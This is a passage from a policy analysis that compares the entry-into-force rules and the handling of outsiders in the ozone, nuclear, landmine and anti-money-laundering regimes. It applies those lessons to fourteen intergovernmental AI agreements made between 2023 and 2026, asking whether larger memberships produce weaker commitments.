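Kosfeld's participants earned about €24 for two hours, or a little over €1 a round, so they gave up little by rejecting an unfair deal. A government that rejected an imperfect AI agreement might expose its citizens to a greater risk of catastrophe, so it might tolerate free riders that a student would not. Higher stakes could also make it less tolerant, if the free rider were a military rival that might get ahead while the agreement was in force.

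It was obvious what a fair agreement looked like because the players were equal, but it isn't obvious among unequal states. The United States might think it fair for everyone to stop at the same level of capability, while China might object that this would preserve the American lead. It is also unclear whose absence would offend the members enough to make them abandon the agreement. They might ignore the absence of a state with no data centres but refuse to start without one that has a tenth of the world's chips.

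The experimenters could easily see and enforce what members did, which is the hardest condition to reproduce in an AI agreement. In Kosfeld's main experiment, the rules bound members to contribute all their points, so none could join and then cheat. Dannenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by McEvoy and others in which members could break their commitments and had to pay for an outside enforcer themselves. In theory this should have worked, but average contributions fell. Members of an AI agreement would have to pay for inspectors, let them into data centres and accept their findings, so a high rate of joining in the laboratory may be a poor guide to how many states would join and then comply.

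## What past treaties show about numbers and outsiders

Governments have made the same choices in their agreements on ozone, nuclear weapons, landmines and money laundering. The membership rules differed widely, and so did the reactions of outsiders.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, it could take effect only after at least eleven states or regional economic organisations had ratified it, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. Neither eleven small users nor two or three large ones could therefore have brought it into force on their own. It took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the text allowed.

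The treaty text published by FCDO (1990), Britain's foreign ministry, defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so importing countries counted towards the threshold as well as manufacturers. The first obligation was mild. From the seventh month, parties had to keep their CFC consumption at or below its 1986 level.

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. Neither used much of the CFCs it controlled in 1986, so the protocol could meet its threshold for taking effect without them. But both expected to make many more refrigerators, and their growing CFC production could eventually have undone much of the members' work.

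Members used both penalties and payments to bring outsiders in. Article 4 required parties to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties within a year, and later to stop importing products that contained them. A non-party was exempt if the parties judged that it was following the rules anyway. Developing countries had ten extra years to phase the chemicals out, and in 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund, paid for by industrialised countries, to help them switch. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member state is now a party.

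*Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) credits the assistance with a considerable part of this success. How much the trade limits added is hard to say, because both the limits and the assistance were in place when the most important outsiders joined. China and India also got better terms than the first members had offered, so drafters who expect to need a particular state later may want to budget for better terms.

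A threshold based on share of computing power would suit an AI agreement better than a simple count of states, but the drafters would have to choose the share carefully. On the customs-based estimates, the United States has 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China has 10 per cent and everyone else has 18 per cent. A two-thirds threshold would make the United States indispensable, but not China. To require both, the threshold would have to be above 90 per cent, because the rest of the world holds 90 per cent without China. The two would then need to be joined by states holding more than 8 of the remaining 18 percentage points, which would give the smaller holders a collective veto.

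The base year would also be a difficulty. The Montreal Protocol's base year was two years old when the treaty took effect, which mattered little in a mature industry. At the current growth rate of AI computing power, the chips in use in the base year would provide less than a tenth of the total two years later.

The biggest difference is that manufacturers could sell substitutes for CFCs, so countries that joined could still have refrigerators. A developer that agrees not to train a more capable system has no equivalent product to sell. Trade limits could still be effective against an outsider that needs the members' chips, but joining would require a much larger sacrifice.

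### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 could take effect only once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other signatories had ratified it. It took effect in March 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, and all other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept inspections of their civil nuclear programmes, and can expect help with nuclear energy in return.

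France and China, two of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, did not join it until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, though nearly every other state has. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Members responded mainly by controlling exports. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting states then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common rules for nuclear sales. In 1992 the group began requiring buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities as a condition of major sales. India, Pakistan and Israel would not accept this, so they lost access to most of the market.

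In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception to its export rules for India. India promised to separate its civil reactors from its military ones, open the civil ones to inspectors and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. Supporters could point out that more Indian reactors would come under inspection. But India kept its weapons and still got much of what NPT members get, and Pakistan soon asked for the same treatment.

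Outsiders also helped members to cheat. A network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold equipment and designs for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea, which were all parties to the NPT when the dealings began. An outsider can therefore weaken an agreement even if its own weapons threaten only its neighbours.

Supply controls may be easier for AI than for nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the goods the nuclear suppliers' group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Fewer governments would therefore have to cooperate to cut off an outsider. But the Indian exception suggests that a single supplier government could restore access for a good customer, and it would have more reason to do so with AI chips,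 which are a far more lucrative export than reactor parts.

Nuclear controls also have advantages over chip controls. Chinese companies can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet, but nobody can use another country's plutonium remotely. Inspectors could separate India's civil reactors from its military ones, but a single data centre can serve customers and train a forbidden system on the same day. Belfield says his case for nuclear-style institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for huge data centres.

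### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids all nuclear explosions. It takes effect 180 days after 44 listed states have ratified it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington think tank, says these are the states that took part in the 1994 to 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The list therefore includes the states most likely to matter, but any one of them can keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

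The Conference on Disarmament, where the treaty was negotiated, decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. Its talks ended in August 1996 without consensus. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. This avoided a veto in the conference, but the treaty still gave 44 states a veto over its entry into force.

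Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. It has 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026), but nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, that India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and that Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

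One country's refusal to ratify a treaty can lead others to refuse. The US Senate voted down the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 to 48 in 1999, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Russia cited the US failure to ratify when it withdrew its own ratification. Some of the other states that have not ratified also link their decision to the American one. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that oversees the treaty, wants the United States, Russia and China to ratify together.

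A long list of states that must ratify would be risky even if every state on it were keen. If each state independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 on the CTBT's list would do so is about 10 per cent. With six states it would be 74 per cent, and with two it would be 90 per cent. An AI agreement that named only the United States and China, or those two and the four main chip-making states, would avoid much of the CTBT's trouble, but the United States or China could still refuse to ratify.

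Members built an international monitoring system without waiting for the nine missing countries. Floyd says it can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. But members can't demand on-site inspections until the treaty is in force.

Most of the outsiders have stopped testing anyway. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and have carried out fewer than a dozen since. Six were North Korea's, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), and the others were India's and Pakistan's in 1998. None of the three countries had signed it.

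The states that signed without ratifying have behaved much more like members than like states that refused to sign. Signing may have restrained them, since it creates a duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose. But the United States had already run more than a thousand tests, so it may have signed partly because it no longer needed to test.

This restraint is less secure than a treaty in force. In late 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia's deputy foreign minister replied that Russia would test only if the United States did so first. IPPNW, an association of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, maintains that every signatory is complying. Since 2019, the US State Department has publicly questioned whether Russia and China are, but both countries deny any violation.

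Outsiders would probably show less restraint with AI than they have with nuclear testing. A state that tests a bomb will almost certainly get caught and may provoke its rivals into testing too. If it already has the results of hundreds of tests, it also learns relatively little from one more. A training run produces no shock wave, and satellite images of a data centre don't reveal what the model inside can do. A developer also expects to earn money from each new model. An informal, unratified halt in AI would therefore need much better monitoring than the nuclear one, and the temptation to break it would be much greater.

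### The landmine ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans antipersonnel landmines. It could enter into force once any 40 states had ratified it, so no large military power could delay it, and it took effect in March 1999, within 18 months of its adoption. Several large military powers have never joined. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* counts 35 states outside the convention, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

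States outside the mine ban convention give different reasons for not joining, according to statements collected in UNODA's *Siem Reap Angkor* (2025). India and Iran say they need mines to defend long borders. Armenia supports the convention but wants its neighbours to commit too, while Azerbaijan says it can't join because of Armenia's military posture. Laos says it lacks the resources to meet the obligations. Funding might persuade Laos to join, but it would do little to persuade Armenia and Azerbaijan, which would probably have to join at the same time.

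The convention has no trade penalty for outsiders. Members have relied on persuasion, help with clearing mines and the bad reputation of a weapon that mostly hurts civilians.

This has worked on some outsiders. India, Israel, Kazakhstan and South Korea have all declared moratoria on exporting mines, and China says it accepts the convention's principles. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the United States, without joining, produced no new mines, used mines only once after the convention took effect (in Afghanistan in 2002), and paid more than any other country to clear them.

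Outsiders' restraint can be partial or temporary, though. South Korea exports no mines but appears to be producing or developing them, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual compliance report. The United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in December 2025 its defence secretary lifted the geographic limits on their use.

Russia has been the most damaging outsider. It has used mines extensively in Ukraine since its invasion in 2022. Between June and August 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave six months' notice that they were leaving, the convention's first withdrawals. All five states are on or near Russia's border, and the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that they cited the "security situation in our region". Lebanon joined in the meantime, so membership fell from 166 to 162.

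The convention has lost more than the fall in membership suggests. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and that Polish officials have talked of exporting mines to allies. Poland's planned stock equals more than a quarter of the 55 million mines that members have destroyed since the convention began. Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028.

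Ukraine could not leave in the same way because the convention doesn't let a state withdraw during an armed conflict. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, a step the other members rejected as unlawful. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Ukraine has since produced and used mines, including types that drones can drop. The strict exit rule kept Ukraine a party to the convention but didn't make it comply.

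The members closest to the threat withdrew first, because of what an outsider did. An AI agreement that leaves out a military rival could lose members the same way. The notice period also matters more for AI, because the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six months. If a member gave six months' notice, the other side might have little time to respond before the lead changed hands.

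The convention's success with some outsiders is probably harder to copy with AI. Armies have other ways to defend a border, so an outsider could give up exporting mines, or even using them, without weakening itself much. Governments expect far more from frontier AI, economically and militarily. A campaign to stigmatize a particular use of AI may work better when that use has little legitimate value.

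### The Financial Action Task Force

A small group can also set rules for nearly every country. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty and so no entry-into-force rule. Its roughly 40 members, including the United States and China, agree on standards and assess one another, and regional bodies apply them elsewhere. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the standards, so most of those committed are outside the group that writes them.

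The FATF puts pressure on countries mainly by listing them publicly. In 2000 and 2001 it listed 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, and by late 2006 it had removed them all. It now keeps one list of places that are working to fix their weaknesses and another of the most serious cases, for which it asks members to make their banks apply extra checks or to take stronger measures. Iran and North Korea have been on the more serious list for years. Pakistan, which is not an FATF member, was on the milder list from 2018 to 2022 and got off it by completing two action plans with 34 items in total.

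Listing a country works because banks almost everywhere need to deal with banks in the member states, particularly to make payments in dollars. A bank may avoid customers in a listed country to save itself trouble. The members don't need to agree on a tariff or bear much of the cost themselves.

Outsiders can respond by changing as little as possible. A government may pass the required law and then rarely prosecute anyone, which is why the FATF assesses both whether a country's rules exist and whether they work. An AI body would face the same problem with a state that created a testing agency but gave it no staff.

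The closest AI equivalents to the payments system are advanced chips and rented computing power. Chip makers and cloud companies could take the banks' role by refusing customers from listed countries. This might work well against a place that rents out data centres with few checks on its customers, because such a place needs both new chips and foreign customers, but it would work less well against a developer that already has its chips.

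But the FATF's members include the strongest states, and the states it pressures are weaker. It has never listed the United States, despite finding serious gaps in American rules on who owns companies. Middle powers that used a list against either of the two leading AI states would be in nearly the opposite position, with weaker states pressuring a stronger one, unless the chip-making states among them were willing to cut off chip supplies.

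### Do deeper treaties have fewer members?

Five cases can't establish whether tougher agreements generally attract fewer members. Bernauer and colleagues compared 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every state. They recorded which features each one had, counted its ratifications up to 2006 and allowed for how long it had been open. They then estimated how much each feature changed the number of ratifications, holding the others constant.

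| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer | Yes |
| Monitoring | 6% more | No |
| Enforcement | 6% more | No |
| A way to settle disputes | 29% more | Yes |
| Assistance for all members | 79% more | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer | Yes |

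Specific targets do seem to put states off, but monitoring and enforcement don't. Assistance has by far the largest effect. In the model, a treaty that would otherwise have 20 members would have about 150 if it offered assistance to developing countries, and still about 105 if it also set numerical targets. (The model multiplies 20 by 7.48 and then by 0.70.)

The results held when Bernauer and colleagues looked separately at rich and poor, large and small, and democratic and autocratic countries. Assistance mattered most to the poorest countries. Requiring unanimous decisions made no significant difference, which is surprising because a state with a veto gives up less control.

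The finding on enforcement is only partly reassuring, because the data recorded each feature only as present or absent, so a weak complaints procedure counted the same as heavy sanctions. Bernauer and colleagues accept that most enforcement provisions in these treaties may exist mainly on paper. A state might join a treaty with a weak inspection clause but refuse one that let foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

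Expected membership may also influence a treaty's terms. Negotiators who want many developing countries to join are more likely to include assistance, so some of its apparent effect may come from other features of the treaties that offer it. And if negotiators soften targets until most states can accept them, the true deterrent effect of strict targets is larger than 30 per cent.

Later work hasn't overturned the main result. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, reports that the few comparisons across treaties, including Slapin and Gray's in 2014, find little support for a trade-off between depth and membership, and describes this as consistent with Gilligan's argument about letting members' obligations differ.

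The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, an example from Gilligan (2004), started in 1947 with 23 members, which made up about 60 per cent of the world's market economies and a much larger share of world trade. Its core members invited a wide range of states and excluded none for being too protectionist. Limits on AI training leave less room for such differences between members' policies.

The Kyoto Protocol had 109 ratifications by the study's count, many more than the 64 the model predicted, but the United States did not ratify it. An AI agreement that offered money and technical help could probably attract a hundred developing countries, but neither the United States nor China needs the help.

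### What the record leaves out

A treaty may have many members and a good record of compliance only because it required little. Bernauer and colleagues quote a 1996 study by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom on the Mediterranean Plan against pollution. The plan's members reached consensus by removing any meaningful restrictions on dumping, and pollution then got worse.

A treaty with strict requirements may still require little of many of its members. The landmine ban requires parties to destroy their stockpiles, and 157 of its 162 parties report that they have none. But only 94 countries have finished destroying stocks, so about 60 of the parties probably had nothing to destroy. Their full compliance is therefore not evidence that the convention disarmed them.

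The opposite mistake is to overlook agreements that never came about. Suppose governments negotiate 60 undemanding treaties and 40 demanding ones. All the undemanding treaties succeed, but 30 of the demanding ones collapse. Each of the 70 surviving treaties has 150 members. A study of only those 70 would find that demanding treaties have as many members as undemanding ones. If we count the failures as having no members, the demanding attempts average fewer than 38.

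Real negotiations have gone uncounted in this way. A UN group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace in 2015, but the group's next round of talks, in 2016 and 2017, ended in deadlock over self-defence and the laws of war, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. That round produced no treaty, so treaty databases omit it. The test ban would also be missing if its supporters had accepted the failure in Geneva.

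Bernauer and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a trade-off at the bargaining stage. But they argue that negotiators don't simply write down what every state already wants, because then all treaties would have similar numbers of members, whereas ratifications in their data range from 1 to 180. This is a fair reply to the claim that design is irrelevant, but the data don't show how many demanding agreements failed before anyone could ratify them.

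Withdrawals provide some of the missing evidence because they show what a state does once it is no longer bound. Poland's order for millions of mines suggests that the convention had been restraining it, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also given it a new reason to want them. Poland did not give notice until 2025, more than three years after the invasion began, which suggests that such an obligation can last for years under pressure.

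## AI agreements among governments since 2023

Governments have issued at least fourteen joint texts on AI since late 2023. Only the Council of Europe's convention clearly creates legal duties about AI, and it binds only the states that ratify it. Governments can sign most of the others without changing any law, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence that they would accept a treaty like the ones on ozone or landmines.

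| Text | Date | States | Notable absences | What members promised | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | 28, plus the EU | No leading AI state | To study frontier risks together | No |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | May 2024 | 10, plus the EU | China | To coordinate their safety institutes | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | 27, plus the EU | China | To agree on thresholds for severe risk | No |
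| Military "blueprint for action" | Sept 2024 | About 60 | China | General principles | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Opened Sept 2024 | 9, plus the EU, on the first day | China, India | To protect human rights when AI is in use | Yes, for those that ratify, once five have |
| Paris summit statement | Feb 2025 | 58 or 61 | United States, Britain | Open, inclusive and ethical AI | No |
| Military AI declaration | Feb 2026 | 35 | United States, China | 20 principles on human responsibility and testing | No |
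| New Delhi declaration | Feb 2026 | More than 80 | No leading AI state | Voluntary cooperation | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 29 | United States, nearly all of Europe | To set up a new body | Probably, on how the body runs |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Sept 2026 | 20, plus the European Commission | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | Support for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body | No |
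| US-China dialogue | Sept to Nov 2026 | 2 | Everyone else | Talks, an incident channel, humans in military decisions | No |
| Paris Call | Nov 2026 | 6 | United States, China, Britain, Japan | A common framework for evaluating models | No |
| UK-Norway statement | Nov 2026 | 2 | (bilateral) | To explore working together | No |
| San Francisco Declaration | Nov 2026 | 10 | China, Taiwan, the Netherlands | To protect AI supply chains | Apparently not |

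Only three of the fourteen entries in the table include both the United States and China: the Bletchley Declaration, the New Delhi declaration and the two countries' bilateral talks. None of the others includes the home states of all eleven leading developers.

### The summit declarations

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the Bletchley Declaration as the culmination of an American and British effort to draw attention to frontier risks. In Carnegie's view, the most substantial results of that effort were voluntary pledges by companies and new national AI safety institutes, neither of which was an obligation between states.

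At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments signed two texts on consecutive days, and more of them signed the second. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, ten states and the European Union agreed on the first day to make the technical work of their publicly backed research institutes compatible. On the second day, 27 states and the European Union promised to agree on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Examples included models that could evade human oversight or help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

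The larger group therefore took on the more ambitious task, though Computer Weekly found that its statement gave few specifics. The smaller group chose a task its members could start at once, and their institutes formed a network that the Paris Call of November 2026 still relies on. Governments have made less progress on the thresholds. More than two years after Seoul, the September call asked for an institution that could convene states when AI systems cross "capability thresholds", but didn't specify them.

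France hosted the next summit, in February 2025, and shifted the agenda from frontier risks towards openness and innovation. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries among the signatories, while *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*, from the Lithuanian site tv3.lt, counted 61. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. DW (2025) reported that US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit against "excessive regulation".

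But the Paris text contained very little regulation. According to *France's AI Action Summit* (CSIS), the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risk, urged countries not to sign because it found the text extremely vague. Britain's objection was closer to the institute's than to Vance's. Its government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security.

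A year later, in New Delhi, more than 80 states, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a declaration. It has the widest membership in the table, and its signatories agreed to very little, mainly to support voluntary projects to share AI tools and knowledge.

### The one convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, Britain, Israel, the United States and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It had not met this requirement a year after it opened.

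The threshold is easy to meet in principle and does not depend on which countries build AI. Andorra, Iceland, Moldova, Norway and San Marino could bring the convention into force by themselves, and none of them has a frontier developer. Like the hypothetical treaty that ten small states ratified, the convention would then be legally in force but have no effect on the developers that matter most.

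Even with the right members, the convention would do little to limit frontier development. Parties must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the convention doesn't cover national defence or most research on systems not yet in use, and parties needn't apply it to activities that protect their national security. They can also choose whether to apply its rules directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. Ratifying might change very little for a European state that already has strict human rights and AI laws.

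Only Council of Europe members, the European Union and the outside states that helped to draft the convention could sign it at first. China was not among them, so its absence is not a refusal. Other states can join only after the convention takes effect, and only if they are invited with the consent of every party. The United States could sign, and did, but its signature alone doesn't bind it to the convention's rules.

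### AI in war

The declaration on military AI of 5 February 2026 is the clearest case of fewer states signing as the text became more specific. Around 60 states, including the United States but not China, had endorsed an earlier "blueprint for action". At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the new declaration, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. Neither the United States nor China signed.

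The new text has 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. Like the blueprint, it is not binding. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were nonetheless uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. This is the problem in the race models, and it seems to discourage some states from making even unenforceable promises. Delegates also told The Straits Times that tension between the United States and its European allies, and doubt about where it would lead, had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements of any kind.

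The declaration may also be less demanding than its 20 principles suggest. Signatories promise to share information about their national oversight only "where consistent with national security", so each can decide how much to share. Ukraine signed while at war, so it presumably didn't expect the principles to hamper its army much.

### Two groups around two leaders

In July 2026, 29 states agreed to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier without getting formal approval. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

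China also promised developing countries 5,000 AI research projects over five years, with training programmes and cooperation centres. This fits the evidence from environmental treaties, where assistance to developing countries was associated with far larger memberships than any other feature was. The founding agreement, like most such agreements, probably binds members on matters such as how the organisation makes decisions. But the main commitment reported with it is China's offer of help, which does not require members to restrain their AI developers.

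The United States leads Pax Silica, a group meant to make the supply chains for AI and semiconductors more secure. It started in December 2025 with the United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. By 15 November 2026, Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had also joined, and all ten signed the San Francisco Declaration, according to the American broadcaster VOA (2026).

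The ten promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, energy supplies and computer networks that AI supply chains need. They also call for coordinated action against economic coercion. This is the closest match in the table to the chip club that the economic models suggest.

Its membership suits that role, since it includes the United States and two of the main chip suppliers, South Korea and Japan, though not Taiwan or the Netherlands. However, the declaration is about keeping technology from outsiders and protecting it from attack. It doesn't limit what the members themselves build, so it leaves a great deal of frontier development in those countries unrestrained.

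China objects to groups of this kind. At the UN Security Council in September, its ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised "exclusive small circles" in technology that make countries pick sides. Such pressure is one way the leading states influence agreements they haven't joined. So far, though, countries have been able to join more than one group. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September call and the San Francisco Declaration.

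### The September call and the Paris Call

Besides mandatory testing, the September call asks companies to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. The 20 states behind it are a varied group, and the list published by the President of the Republic of Finland includes Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova and South Africa as well as rich European countries. (The Straits Times described Singapore as the only Asian country involved, but the list also has Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.)

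Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders, and that supporters must keep looking for ways to involve more countries. His foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has since suggested a way to do this. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), he told the UN General Assembly that states should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the UN's approach to climate change. States would first join a treaty with general aims and negotiate firmer duties later. This is the opposite of starting with a small, strict group. The risk is that states may join the first treaty but not accept the later duties, as when the United States joined the climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol that followed.

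Britain, France and India were all missing from the September list, probably for different reasons.

France seems to support most of the September call's content. Seven weeks after that call, it launched the Paris Call, which cites the September text as groundwork. France may have preferred to lead its own initiative.

The day after the launch, Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that Britain was under pressure to sign. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had already said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement while Britain chaired the G20 in 2027, according to Stanciuc. Since then, Britain has signed the San Francisco Declaration and a statement with Norway, but not the Paris Call.

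India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, asked at the time that the concerns of the Global South not lose priority. Outlook India's *'Need Greater Inclusion'* reports his remarks alongside the September call but doesn't give them as the reason India stayed out. The call does promise countries in all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation, and Kenya and South Africa found that acceptable.

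The Paris Call is narrower and more detailed. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), signatories agreed to strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Signatories will also publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

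An outsider could check whether many of these tasks have been done. In a year's time, for example, someone could find out whether the repository exists and what is in it. The strictest passage of the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, commits signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". But national authorities set or recognise those standards, so a government could comply by recognising weak ones.

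The official copies of the call differ on verification. The Élysée's version includes it among the areas that need urgent results, while the Prime Minister of Canada's leaves it out. The difference may be a drafting slip, but it matters because verification would let members know whether the others were keeping their promises.

Ten governments, including France and the United States, took part in the Paris meeting, but only six signed the Paris Call. Japan, Sierra Leone, Britain and the United States did not. Five of the six had already signed the September call, so France was the only new signatory that day.

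### The United States and China

The United States does not want a global agreement to control AI. Trump told the UN in September that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control". When asked about closer cooperation with China, he said he would rather not, because "we're leading by a lot". This resembles Aarne and Petrie's model, in which the leading state stays out of a treaty if it is confident enough of winning.

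His administration is willing to restrict AI on its own, however. In June it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. At that month's G7 summit, SecurityWeek reported, President Macron was glad that American officials recognised the danger but criticised the measure as nationalist. The United States seems to object mainly to sharing the decision with other states.

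China is more open to international rules, at least in principle. Fu Cong called for a "consensus-based global governance framework" and an important role for the UN. But a framework that requires consensus would give China a veto over its content, so his support doesn't show that China would accept strict limits.

Even so, the two governments have agreed on a few things with each other. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) wrote that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

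Two months later the channel was still not working. VOA reported in mid-November that communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use their next meeting to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi said something similar, but only about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent announced the new understanding in a television interview, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no inspections or other ways to check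 compliance.

Both sides also give up relatively little under the understanding. Most commanders presumably want to keep control of their own forces. Bessent stressed that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their technological lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. The two states can therefore cooperate on a shared danger while competing over AI development, but this doesn't mean they are close to limiting that development.

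### Do larger groups agree only on generalities?

Seven of the fourteen agreements have more than 25 member states, and none of the seven limits what a member may build. In that sense, the claim that large memberships produce only general language is right.

The 27 states at Seoul set themselves a definite task, though they have not finished it, and the text that 35 states agreed to at A Coruña was specific enough to deter others. Large groups can also create institutions. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly, with 193 members, set up an independent scientific panel on AI without a vote. The panel can study the risks but has no power to restrict anyone. According to Outlook India, it has since examined an incident involving AI agents and described a possible loss of human control as a matter of collective security.

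Small groups mostly don't do better than large ones, and the claim's suggestion that they do is its bigger problem. Britain and Norway are close allies, but their *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), issued on 12 November, commits their ministers only to "explore" working together in six areas, from computing infrastructure to AI security. The United States and China, also a group of two, had not got a single communication channel working after two months.

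Some small groups produced practical work or a more detailed plan. The ten at Seoul linked their institutes, and the six in Paris wrote the fullest list of tasks. The members of both groups already agreed on a good deal, so their small size may not explain these results.

The Council of Europe convention is the only text that clearly creates legal duties about AI, and it started with few signatories. But 46 member states, eleven outside states and the European Union had the chance to negotiate it, so many more governments could shape the text than first signed it. One case is also little evidence that agreements with fewer members are more likely to be binding. Six of the fourteen texts in the table have ten states or fewer, so a text picked at random would have a 43 per cent chance of being one of them.

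### Do stronger texts drive states away?

The drop from about 60 to 35 states backing texts on military AI suggests that more specific terms can reduce the number of signatories. The United States' decisions also suggest this, since it rejected the more specific text at A Coruña and signed the very mild one at New Delhi later the same month.

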